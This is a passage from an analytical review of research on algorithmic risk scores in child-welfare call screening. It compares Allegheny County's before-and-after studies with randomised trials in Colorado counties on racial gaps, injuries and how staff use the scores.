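| 14 or less | 45% | 40% |

(The paper says in one place that staff screened in 29.5% of white children against the rule. Its own totals imply 19.5%, which is the figure behind this table.)

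The overall racial gap was smaller than under the rule because staff followed the score only loosely, for children of either race. Random decisions would have produced no gap, whatever the scores were. But within both score ranges, staff investigated Black children slightly more often than white children. Had they treated the two groups identically within each range, the overall gap would have been about five points instead of nine.

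The ranges are wide, so some of the difference within them may reflect differences in risk. 37% of Black children merited a flag, compared with 22% of white children, so Black children in the top range probably had higher scores on average. De-Arteaga and colleagues made a closer comparison by adding race to their regression model. Before the launch, a referral involving a Black child still had about 1.5 times the odds of an investigation. Staff responded similarly to each additional point of score regardless of the child's race.

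This makes targeted corrections a less likely explanation for the result, although some screeners told interviewers that they took prejudice in reports into account. A supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that the smaller gap was "not the intention, just the outcome".

Cheng and colleagues contrast their result with studies of courts, where judges' discretion has often widened racial gaps. In a 2019 study of bail in Kentucky, for example, Alex Albright found that judges overrode low and moderate risk scores more often for Black defendants. Judging by the table, Allegheny's staff did something similar with scores of 14 or less. But Allegheny's score alone would have produced a very large racial gap, so almost any departure from it made decisions more equal.

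### Staff with the score against staff before it

Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 GPS referrals from January 2010 to September 2019. They classed a referral as Black if it involved at least one Black child, and as white if it involved a white child and no Black child. They excluded referrals that involved neither Black nor white children, referrals of families who already had an open case, and referrals from truancy courts.

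Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares the change in one group with the change in another over the same period:

screened in = β₀ + β₁*Black* + β₂*After* + β₃(*Black* × *After*) + controls + year + month

*Black* is 1 for a Black referral and 0 for a white one, and *After* is 1 once the tool was in use. β₃ is zero if screening changed equally for both groups and negative if the gap narrowed. The controls are the types of allegation, the kind of caller, the children's ages, the number of children, and any mention of drugs or alcohol.

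Before the tool, staff screened in Black referrals 10.9 percentage points more often than white ones. After the tool was introduced, the gap narrowed by 3.3 points, or 31% (95% confidence interval about 1.9 to 4.7 points). Most of the narrowing came from a drop in the screen-in rate for Black referrals. Without statistical adjustment, that rate fell by about four points, while the rate for white referrals fell by less than one.

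The researchers also compared referrals with the same score. They used only referrals since 2013, the period for which they had comparable scores. The earlier racial gap was 6.4 points after adjustment, and it narrowed by 3.1 points, or 48%.

The studies' estimates of the gap can now stand side by side, in percentage points:

| Study | Before the tool | Staff with the tool | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
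| Cheng and colleagues | 11.3 | 9.0 | 20 |
| Stapleton and colleagues | 7.8 | 7.1 | 17.9 |
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | 9 | 9 | 15 |
| Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 7.6 | Not estimated |

All four studies found that staff investigated Black children more often, both before and after the tool's launch. Every study that estimated the effect of the score alone found that it would have widened the gap. Estimates of how much the gap narrowed after the launch range from zero to about three points.

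### High-risk referrals and the rebound

The tool narrowed the racial gap most where the county had set a default to investigate. Among referrals with a recalculated score of 18 to 20, the gap fell by 6.0 points, or about 65%. The estimates for lower scores also pointed towards a narrower gap. Rittenhouse and colleagues conclude that the default accounted for much of the narrowing, because it left staff less room to treat similar high-risk families differently.

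The yearly estimates support this. The gap across all referrals dropped sharply in 2016 and then partly returned, while the gap among high-risk referrals dropped and stayed down. If both estimates are right, the gap must have widened again mainly among families below the high-risk cut-off, where staff could decide freely.

Some of the drop in 2016 probably had nothing to do with the score. The tool started in August, so seven months of the year came before it, and the gap was unusually small in the second quarter. Compared with that quarter alone, the overall gap hardly seems to shrink after the launch. The small gap that spring may have been chance, since Rittenhouse and colleagues found no consistent trend in the earlier years.

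Difference-in-differences also assumes that the gap would have stayed the same without the tool. The paper reports no known related changes by the county at the tool's launch, but the new home-visit rules and screeners' larger role date from the same time. These would bias the result only if they affected Black and white families differently and did so mostly at the top of the risk scale.

Rittenhouse and colleagues also found that, among the 29 screeners who handled at least 20 calls in each period, racial gaps varied less after the launch, and the screeners with the most extreme gaps moved closer to the rest. This might mean the tool restrained the most uneven screeners. However, a screener with only about 20 calls can easily have a large gap by chance, so some of the early extremes may have been noise.

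### How a more unequal score can narrow the gap

In a blog post about the study by Cheng and colleagues, joint lead author Logan Stapleton asked how an algorithm with more unequal recommendations could lead staff to make less unequal decisions. A possible answer is that the gap may arise partly because Black families have higher scores on average and partly because staff treat Black and white families with the same score differently. A default can shrink the second part of the gap by more than it enlarges the first.

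As a hypothetical example, suppose 40% of Black referrals and 20% of white referrals are high-risk. Suppose also that the default raises the investigation rate for high-risk referrals to 80% for both groups, and nothing else changes.

| | Before the default | With the default | Score alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk Black referrals | 70% | 80% | 100% |
| High-risk white referrals | 50% | 80% | 100% |
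| Other Black referrals | 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Other white referrals | 35% | 35% | 0% |
| All Black referrals | 52% | 56% | 40% |
| All white referrals | 38% | 44% | 20% |
| Gap in points | 14 | 12 | 20 |

The default narrows the racial gap in investigations by bringing in high-risk white families whom staff used to screen out. Letting the score alone decide would widen the gap, because staff would then investigate only high-risk families, and twice as many Black families as white families are high-risk.

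Rittenhouse and colleagues suggest that the tool had a similar effect in Allegheny, adding a disproportionate number of high-risk white families to those investigated. But this can't explain the whole change. The screen-in rate for Black referrals fell overall in the county's data, so staff must also have screened out more of the lower-scoring Black referrals.

Cheng and colleagues also suggest that the score might have prompted screeners to think about their own biases, or that staff might have become more even-handed for unrelated reasons. They conclude that the reduction "can be attributed to human workers" whether or not those workers used the score. Staff did make every decision, but that doesn't explain why their decisions changed. If the default led a supervisor to investigate a white family whom staff would previously have screened out, both the supervisor and the tool contributed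 to the reduction.

### Why De-Arteaga and colleagues found no change

De-Arteaga and colleagues reported that the tool's launch neither widened nor narrowed racial disparities. Staff screened in 68% of referrals involving a Black child and 59% of others before the launch, and 62% and 53% afterwards, a gap of nine percentage points in both periods.

Their study covers January 2015 to December 2017, so its baseline is much shorter than that of a study starting in 2010. The small gap in spring 2016 therefore affects the baseline more, which makes any later fall harder to see. Their entire later period also fell during the scoring fault, when the flag was missing from 69% of the referrals that should have had it. If the default reduces disparities, it should have reduced them less when it rarely appeared.

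The fault can't be the full explanation, because Rittenhouse and colleagues found the sharpest overall drop in those same early months. They say the fault does not affect their analysis because they sorted referrals by recalculated scores. Using recalculated scores keeps the groups comparable over time, but screeners saw wrong scores for much of the period.

The samples differ too. De-Arteaga and colleagues studied 23,626 referrals, less than a third as many, and compared Black referrals with all others, including those with neither Black nor white children. In a sample that size, random variation could obscure a change of two or three points, and rounding to whole percentages could obscure more.

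Their regression also splits the effect of the launch into separate terms for the score, the flag and race, and none of the terms for a change in racial disparity is significant. But in the linear version of the model, the estimates for correctly scored referrals suggest that the racial gap narrowed by about three points where no flag was due, and by a further four or five points where a flag was due. The total for referrals due a flag is close to the six points that Rittenhouse and colleagues found for high-risk referrals. The standard errors are 3.8 and 3.4 points, so the estimates are also consistent with no change.

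The two papers therefore conflict less than their summaries suggest. De-Arteaga and colleagues had too little data to detect a modest reduction, so their failure to find one does not show that there was none. Running the 2026 paper's screening analysis on 2015 to 2017 alone would be a direct test, but the paper reports no such analysis.

### Families in poorer neighbourhoods

The same 2022 paper compared referrals involving a child from a poor neighbourhood with all other referrals. It counted a neighbourhood as poor if at least 20% of households were below the poverty line. The raw figures changed more than they did for race. Before the tool's launch, staff screened in 66% of referrals from poor neighbourhoods and 61% of the rest. Afterwards the rates were 58% and 57%, so the gap fell from five percentage points to one. If the score had decided which referrals to screen in, the rates would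 have been 65% and 54%.

The regression doesn't confirm that the tool caused this, because its terms for a change at the launch are close to zero. In both periods, there is weak evidence that staff responded more strongly to risk in poorer areas. They were less likely to investigate a family from a poorer neighbourhood than a similar family elsewhere when the score was below about 10, and more likely to when it was higher. Neither of the terms behind this pattern is significant at the researchers' 0.01 threshold.

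Neighbourhood is also a rough measure of a family's income. A poor family in a rich area counts as not poor, although its public-service records could still raise its score.

### Removals from home

Rittenhouse and colleagues found that the racial gap in removals also narrowed. Before the tool launched, courts more often removed at least one child within three months of a referral if it involved a Black child. Using only GPS referrals, they estimate that the launch reduced this gap by 1.9 percentage points, or about half.

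To account for other changes in the county, they then compared GPS referrals with CPS referrals, which staff must investigate regardless of the score. This comparison includes about 55,000 referrals and starts in 2015 because the county had deleted older CPS records. Without controls, the removal gap narrowed by 1.9 points for GPS referrals and 0.2 for CPS referrals, a difference of about 1.6 points. With controls, the difference is 1.7 points, or 48% of the earlier gap.

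This estimate is significant only at the 10% level, and its 95% interval runs from roughly zero to 3.5 points. It is also surprisingly large. The tool can affect removals only by changing which families staff investigate. For a 3.3-point change in investigations to produce a 1.7-point change in removals, about half of the affected investigations would have to end in a removal, but only 9% of GPS investigations did.

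Changes in the mix of families investigated could explain part of the difference. Staff might have investigated more high-risk white families and fewer low-risk ones, without investigating many more white families in total. But the true effect on removals may well be smaller than 1.7 points.

### Whether the gap was justified

A narrower gap is not necessarily fairer. If a larger share of the Black children referred were in danger, perhaps because poverty is linked to maltreatment, a higher investigation rate for them could be right. Cheng and colleagues say that their study doesn't separate warranted from unwarranted differences, and that equalising rates without regard to children's needs could do harm.

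Rittenhouse and colleagues tried to separate the unwarranted part of the racial gap from the rest by comparing Black and white children with the same potential for future maltreatment. They defined that potential as whether a child would enter foster care within six months if left at home. Nobody can observe this for children whom staff investigated, so the researchers calculated a range that should contain the unwarranted gap. The range was 8.8 to 10.4 points before the tool and 6.2 to 7.2 afterwards. On this measure, a large part of the overall gap was unwarranted, and most of that part remained after the tool was introduced.

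They also counted screening mistakes. A false negative was a screened-out referral followed by a removal within six months. They defined a false positive in two ways, as a screened-in referral with no removal within six months or as a screened-in referral in which investigators substantiated no allegation. The rates below are shares of all GPS referrals for each group.

| Mistake | White, before | White, after | Black, before | Black, after |
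|---|---|---|---|---|
| False negative | 1.50% | 1.17% | 3.02% | 2.70% |
| False positive, no removal | 37.0% | 35.6% | 42.8% | 41.2% |
| False positive, nothing substantiated | 21.7% | 17.8% | 24.8% | 20.2% |

Every rate fell, and the researchers conclude that the tool reduced disparities while improving decisions for both groups. That would address the worry that staff had closed the gap by neglecting Black children in danger.

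False negatives fell by 22% for white referrals and 11% for Black ones, but a general decline in removals could explain the whole fall. The paper's figures for CPS referrals, where the tool played no part in screening decisions, imply that removals within six months fell by about 25% for white referrals and 20% for Black ones.

A drop in removals could not have produced the fall in false positives, because it would leave more investigations that end without a removal. Among CPS referrals, both kinds of false positive became more common. Some of the fall in false positives for GPS referrals of Black children probably came from investigating fewer of those referrals. A false-positive rate that counts all referrals drops whenever staff investigate fewer families, even if they are no better at choosing which families to investigate.

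For both races, false negatives fell only among high-risk referrals. Investigations without a removal became less common at lower scores but more common among high-risk families, as one would expect when the default is to investigate. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that the benefits probably outweigh the additional investigations, since a high-risk family may receive useful services even if no child is removed. They acknowledge that they don't know the drawbacks and benefits of an investigation or how these differ by race.

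### The public dispute

The disagreement had reached the public four years before the 2026 paper. On 29 April 2022, the Associated Press' *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* reported the Carnegie Mellon findings, including the figures of 32.5% and 20.8% for children whose scores called for a mandatory investigation. The reporters could not identify any family the tool had affected, because court records are sealed and families aren't allowed to know their scores.

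County officials did not dispute the reporters' figures, but said the research was "hypothetical" and had used old data. Erin Dalton, the department's director, said the county would never use the tool alone and that staff could always override it. By then, the researchers had repeated their analysis on the county's newer data and reached much the same result.

Like the county, Rittenhouse and colleagues object to the comparison with the score alone, calling it "purely theoretical" because the developers never designed the tool to work without people. That is a fair reason not to treat an 18-point gap as something Allegheny's families experienced. But the comparison is still useful because it estimates what would happen if a county automated screening to save money, which critics have worried might happen. It is also relevant to how freely staff should be able to override a default, since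 a default partly automates some decisions.

Two of the three researchers who wrote the 2026 paper, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, helped build the tool. They disclose this, along with continuing work for the county and interests in a data-analytics company. Katherine Rittenhouse, the lead author, was not one of the developers. The conflict of interest is a reason to check the study carefully, but it doesn't show that the results are wrong. The paper also reports several results that weaken its case, including the rebound.

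In 2022 the county gave the Associated Press an unpublished paper in which the tool's developers had found "no statistically significant effect of the algorithm" on the racial gap in investigation rates. The 2026 paper reports a clearly significant effect. The news report gives no details of the earlier sample or method, so it is hard to tell whether the results differ because of more data or a different analysis.

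Kath Xu, a lawyer at the ACLU, asked the Associated Press whether a tool that left disparities "essentially level" was worth more than a million dollars. The 2026 results are a partial answer, since they suggest a lasting improvement for high-risk families but a much less certain one for everyone else. Other researchers can apply to the county for the same data and could repeat the analysis with different baseline years to see how much of the overall reduction depends on that choice.

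## Trials that showed or withheld a score at random

Researchers in Allegheny County mostly had to compare decisions before and after the tool arrived. Two Colorado counties randomly chose which referrals came with a score, so their staff worked with and without scores in the same months and under the same rules. The trials can therefore show whether a score changes decisions, but not whether staff would catch a wrong score, because neither county had a known scoring fault like Allegheny's.

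### The Larimer County trial

In *Better Together?*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report on a trial that ran from November 2020 to March 2022 in one of Colorado's largest counties. They don't name the county, but Allegheny County Department of Human Services identifies it as Larimer County. Rhema Vaithianathan, who helped build the AFST, also led development of the tool used in the trial.

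Most referrals in the county go to a team that meets the next weekday morning. Each team has about five members, including at least one supervisor. After someone reads the caller's account aloud, one member, usually the supervisor, looks up the score. The team then talks until everyone agrees. Teams screen in about 30% of referrals.

The tool predicts the same outcome as the AFST on the same scale, but it relies mainly on the family's earlier child-welfare records and doesn't use the current allegation. Its screen shows a score for every child, with the highest most prominent, and a chart of the probability behind each score (under 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for 15 and 48% for 20). Larimer's teams could see siblings' scores and the probabilities, neither of which Allegheny shows its screeners, but they seem to have discussed only the number from 1 to 20.

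When a household first appeared in the trial, the system randomly assigned its score to be shown or withheld, and the household kept that assignment if it was reported again. When the score was withheld, the team still opened the tool and wrote "No Score" in its notes. Because both groups went through the same routine, any difference between them should come from the score itself.

The analysis covers 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals. The random assignment did not go entirely to plan. A coding error made some assignments depend on the number of siblings, and the researchers dropped 238 children whose original status the system had overwritten. They found no sign that the remaining groups differed at the start. Their main estimate comes from a simple regression:

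*Y* = δ₀ + δ₁*A* + sibling-group size + error

*Y* is an outcome for one child. *A* is 1 if the team could see a score at the child's first referral and 0 if it could not. δ₁ is the average effect of that access on *Y*, whether or not the team looked at the score.

### Fewer injuries, with some doubt

Access to the score did not change the share of children the teams investigated. Grimon and Mills used statewide hospital records to find out what happened to the children afterwards. They counted visits starting 30 days after the referral, because an investigation can itself lead to a doctor's visit.

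| Type of hospital visit | Visits per child without the score | Change with the score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| High priority (emergency, urgent or trauma) | 0.543 | −13% | 0.112 |
| Injury | 0.166 | −21% | 0.068 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 0.137 | −12% | 0.335 |
| Substance abuse or exposure | 0.079 | −44% | 0.063 |
| Assault or self-harm | 0.015 | −34% | 0.142 |
| Maltreatment recorded by a doctor | 0.012 | −16% | 0.585 |

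The trial's best-known result, a 21% fall in injuries, is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a fall of about 43% to a rise of about 2%. All six estimates are in the same direction, but they are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because one visit can count in several categories.

The researchers also combined the six measures, with equal weight, into a "harm index". Access lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations, with a p-value of 0.046. For comparison, children whom a court removed during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than the rest. Most of the benefit may have gone to a few children in serious trouble. The share in the worst 1% of the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%, or by roughly 20 children. The researchers had chosen the six measures in advance, but not the index or the test of the worst 1%.

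The groups did not differ detectably in re-referrals or removals. Courts removed only about 2% of the children, so the trial could easily have missed a real change in removals.

The estimates also changed between versions of the paper. An earlier abstract, in the American Economic Association's *Decision-Making in Child Protective Services* (2024), reported a 32% fall in injuries. It also reported that teams with the score investigated more low-risk and fewer high-risk children, a strange result for a risk tool. The February 2026 version traces that pattern to 544 children whose referrals went to overflow teams that never opened the tool, and the pattern disappears when those children are excluded. Excluding them is reasonable, but it shows how much the results can depend on which children are included.

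### Decisions that did not follow the score

The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, lists the screen-in rate among its main outcomes, to be compared across children's risk scores. In Allegheny, even before staff had the scores, they screened in higher-scoring families more often. In Larimer, the screen-in rate hardly rose with the score, and showing teams the score barely changed that.

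Grimon and Mills offer two reasons for the flat pattern. First, state law often requires or rules out an investigation regardless of the family's history. For example, a clear allegation of sexual abuse requires one. Second, many high-scoring families already have the county's attention. Within the previous year, the county had investigated 30% of the children with the highest score.

Most of the Allegheny studies also exclude referrals that the county must investigate, whereas 43% of the Larimer referrals included an allegation of abuse. If the law obliges a team to investigate many children with no history, the screen-in rate will rise less steeply with the score. That helps to explain why the rate varied little with the score, but not why this was still true when teams had the score.

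Yet the teams seem to have chosen different children to investigate when they had the score. Among children they screened out, later harm was 0.06 standard deviations lower with the score, although this difference was not significant at the 5% level (p ≈ 0.07). Among children they sent for investigation, the share found to have an injury rose from 6% without the score to 11% with it. Investigators were not told the score, so this increase probably reflects which children the teams sent them.

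These estimates are consistent only if investigations prevent a lot of harm. The number of visits did not change, so less harm among screened-out children means that the teams had moved riskier children into the investigated group. That shift alone should have raised harm in the investigated group by about 0.14 standard deviations. For overall harm to fall as much as the trial found, the visits must have prevented all of that increase and slightly more. This is possible, but it would be a large effect for a home visit, and chance may have exaggerated one or both estimates.

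### How a score could help without being followed

The score measures a family's risk, not how much a visit would reduce it. Suppose one family scores 19. The county investigated it four months ago, and the new call repeats an old complaint. The child's chance of injury is 20% without a visit and 19% with one. A second family scores 9, but the father has just moved out and the mother has started drinking. The child's chance of injury there is 10% without a visit and 5% with one. The score ranks the first family higher, but a team with time for one visit would prevent more harm by visiting the second.

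A team that chose well between these two families would appear to ignore the score. Grimon and Mills think the score could still have helped the team choose. Family histories are long and scattered, so a number that summarises them leaves more time for the new allegation. A high score might also prompt the team to ask what has changed since the last report.

The notes that teams typed during their meetings give this account some support. Teams with the score were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody, and 4.3 points more likely to use words such as "new", "prior" or "immediate". These differences are small, and the topics in the notes only weakly indicate whether a team had the score. Given one note from a team with the score and one from a team without it, a model trained on those topics identified which was which only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for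 guessing. A team that sees a score of 17 may also write more about the past simply to explain the score.

Better support comes from the referrals where the score seemed to help. About half the children were on referrals whose notes contained a sign of doubt, such as a question mark or the word "unclear", and nearly all the fall in harm was among them. The researchers found the same for discussions that lasted at least 15 minutes and for children with a recent hospital visit. Their explanation predicts this pattern, because a summary of the family's history should be most useful in complicated cases. But those children also had more harm to prevent, which would produce a similar pattern under almost any explanation.

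The researchers can't rule out that the score instead worked as a reminder to consider the family's history, in which case the exact number would matter little.

### Racial gaps in a mostly white county

In Larimer, teams that did not see the score investigated Black children about 20 percentage points more often than other children. The gap was about 60 points among children with below-median scores. Teams that saw the score investigated low-scoring Black children about as often as other low-scoring children. Grimon and Mills suggest that a low score gave teams a reference point other than a stereotype.

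That would be a remarkable change, but the sample includes only 170 Black children. When they are divided by risk level and by whether screeners could see the score, the smallest group has 23 children. One family with three children could move that group's rate by 13 percentage points. Across all Black children, showing the score lowered the screen-in rate by an estimated 13 points, but that estimate is also imprecise.

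The evidence on health gaps is weaker still. The estimates suggest that access to the scores reduced differences in harm by race, ethnicity, sex and income by half or more, but none of these reductions is statistically significant. Earlier drafts reported a highly significant joint result, which the researchers later traced to an error in how their statistical software handled repeated variable names. In its 2024 review of the research, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services cited a 50% reduction in the Black–white gap in screen-ins and a 56% reduction in the gap in injury hospitalisations, but these figures came from a 2022 version of the trial paper and now look much less certain than they did then.

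### The Douglas County trial

Douglas County, also in Colorado, introduced its tool in February 2019 as a year-long randomised trial, according to the Centre for Social Data Analytics' *Douglas County Decision Aid*. Its scores predict the same outcome on the same scale, using child-welfare and public-benefit records. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (2019) describes how its developers also checked it against cases of severe, near-fatal and fatal maltreatment.

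Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman published the results in 2025. According to a summary by Eiermann and colleagues, who include all three, teams with the score were slightly more likely to screen in high-risk referrals but no less likely to screen in low-risk ones. (The summary's wording is that caseworkers were "no less likely to screen out low-risk cases".) The Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that access to the score also shortened the time spent on each referral by about 5%. Recorded meetings in Douglas took about 12 minutes per referral, so a 5% saving would be a little over half a minute.

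The trial provides little evidence about whether children were better off. Grimon and Mills explain that it had too little statistical power to detect effects on later outcomes, partly because of pandemic disruption and partly because of how it assigned the scores. The trial randomly assigned which team had the tool each day, so a family reported more than once could have its score shown one time and hidden the next. If each referral had an even chance of having its score shown, a team would see the score of a family with three referrals at least once with a probability of seven in eight. The longer researchers follow such families, the less the two groups differ in whether a team has seen their scores.

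In *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) studied a third county, a large one in the western United States, where the software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. This difference was an accident of the software, not a randomised trial. Using about 130,000 records, they found that access to scores made teams somewhat less likely to screen in low-risk referrals and had no effect on higher-risk ones. The effect faded over time.

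The score mattered a little at the top of the scale in Douglas and a little at the bottom in this third county, but it didn't matter at either end in Larimer. In all three, a score without a default changed the overall pattern of screening only slightly.

### What the Douglas teams said

Researchers rarely hear staff discuss a real score. Eiermann and colleagues filmed 52 team meetings in Douglas soon after the tool was introduced and could transcribe 41, covering 207 referrals. Some of these referrals went to teams that could see the score.

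Teams first spent about three minutes on the family's past records, then four and a half on the new report and three on discussion. They were supposed to open the tool only after reaching a view. Sometimes they guessed the score before seeing it, as Allegheny's screeners do. In one meeting a caseworker guessed 8, learned that the score was 15, asked about the family's history and decided to "stick with 8".

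When a very high or very low score agreed with the team's decision, the team welcomed it and moved on. One caseworker said that a matching score "makes sense". The researchers never saw a team question a score it agreed with. This is a weakness in how the teams used the tool, because a wrong score can agree with a wrong decision. If a team had already decided to close a referral and the tool returned a falsely low score, the team would have had no reason to reconsider its decision.

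Scores in the middle of the range annoyed people. One team that could not decide on a complicated referral turned to the tool and got an 8, which did not help. A caseworker elsewhere said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." The screen showed the chance of removal at each score. A team could have agreed on a level of risk that justified an investigation, but none did.

Teams talked about the score most when they disagreed with it, usually to explain why they thought it was wrong. They argued that it gave too much weight to old history, or to particular facts such as a parent's drinking, and that it missed context. In one case, the tool gave a score of 19 to a child whose family faced an allegation of neglect. A caseworker pointed out that the child had food and soap and had eventually made it home from school, and the team screened the referral out.

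Some of these explanations were good, because the tool left out the new report and so could not account for a recent divorce or injury. Others were guesses. For example, teams expected a parent's criminal record to raise the score, although the Douglas tool did not use criminal records. Caseworkers had received three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials.

The researchers found only two decisions that changed after a team saw the score, and both moved towards investigation. In one, the team had been about to close a report of physical abuse that lacked important details. The score was 16, and a caseworker persuaded the others to take a child's unexplained cuts more seriously. In the other, the team had planned to screen out an allegation of sexual abuse because the child already had an open referral. After seeing a score of 20, the team alerted the colleagues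 handling that referral and proposed investigating the two together.

In both cases the team already had a reason to investigate, and the high score made that reason harder to dismiss. No team dropped an investigation because of a low score. This fits the trial's main result. It also fits a fear of missing a child in danger, which may also explain why Allegheny's staff resisted falsely low scores. But two cases are too few to establish a tendency.

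Eiermann and colleagues also tested whether teams screened in higher-scoring referrals more often. They found no significant association, but the estimate is imprecise. If a team had a 30% chance of screening in one referral, the results are consistent with a chance of anywhere from about 14% to 43% for another with a score ten points higher. Even a precise finding of no association would not prove that the scores had no influence, because testing for influence requires a comparison with teams that could not see the scores.

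The caseworkers knew that researchers were filming them, which may have made them consult the score more dutifully than usual or defend their own reasoning more carefully. But they did not know what the researchers wanted to find out, and they chatted freely about their private lives, so they were probably not choosing every word carefully. The recordings also come from the tool's first months, before teams had much experience of when it was right.

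### Four differences from Allegheny

Colorado's trials are better designed than the Allegheny comparisons for isolating the effect of a score, but they tested it under different conditions.

| | Allegheny | Larimer | Douglas |
|---|---|---|---|
| When staff see the score | After their own review | After hearing the allegation, before discussing it | After discussion and a first decision |
| Default | Investigate at the top, screen out at the bottom | None | None |
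| Who decides | A screener recommends and a supervisor decides | A team, unanimously | A team, by consensus |
| Families | About half of referrals involve a Black child | 4% of children are Black; 29% have no child-welfare history | Children with a score of 20 have a 35% chance of removal, against 48% in Larimer |

The default is the most convincing explanation for Allegheny's stronger response, because staff there also responded more strongly to the high-risk notice than to a high number alone. Colorado's teams, who saw only numbers, behaved much like Allegheny's staff did just below the cut-off. Colorado's teams also faced less pressure than Allegheny's staff. In Larimer, using the tool was voluntary and nobody was penalised for ignoring it.

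Giving a score more influence over decisions does not necessarily improve them. Grimon and Mills asked whether Larimer would have gained from a rule like Allegheny's that made investigations compulsory for high-scoring children. Among children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out, later harm was almost 0.6 standard deviations above average when teams could not see the score, and 0.1 above when they could. Teams who saw the score were apparently already finding most of the high-scoring children who needed a visit, so compulsory investigations would have added little. This result is based on few children, and its p-value is 0.07.

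The effect of timing is harder to judge because neither trial varied it. Larimer's teams saw the score before they began their discussion, but they were not the ones who followed it most closely. The Douglas teams saw it last and moved slightly towards it at the top of the scale. This counts a little against a strong anchoring effect, which should have been greatest where teams saw the score early, but the counties differ in too many other ways for a fair test. It is plausible that asking for a judgement first protects staff from the score's influence, but this remains a conjecture.

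It is also unknown whether teams are better than individuals at resisting a score's influence. A team member who is swayed by the score has to persuade the others, as the caseworker did over the child's cuts. An Allegheny screener can change a recommendation alone, although a supervisor still reviews it. In Larimer, larger teams showed somewhat greater benefits for disadvantaged children, but team size was not randomly assigned, and every team had more than one member.

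*Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports on a newer trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors used the score to decide which cases needed closer scrutiny. Access to the score increased foster-care placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and reduced later referrals. The researchers found no evidence of wider racial gaps. The score may have had a clear effect on what the county did for high-risk children because supervisors are easier to sway than teams, or because a score can influence the choice of how closely to look at a case more than the judgment of whether the law allows an investigation.

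The mix of families in the Larimer trial probably limits how far its results apply elsewhere. The score summarizes past records, so it can't add much for the 29% of children in the trial who had no child-welfare history. If scores help most when histories are long and confusing, Allegheny's screeners might gain more from them than Larimer's teams did, but nobody has tested this. The trial also included too few Black children to establish how showing or hiding scores would affect racial gaps in Allegheny.
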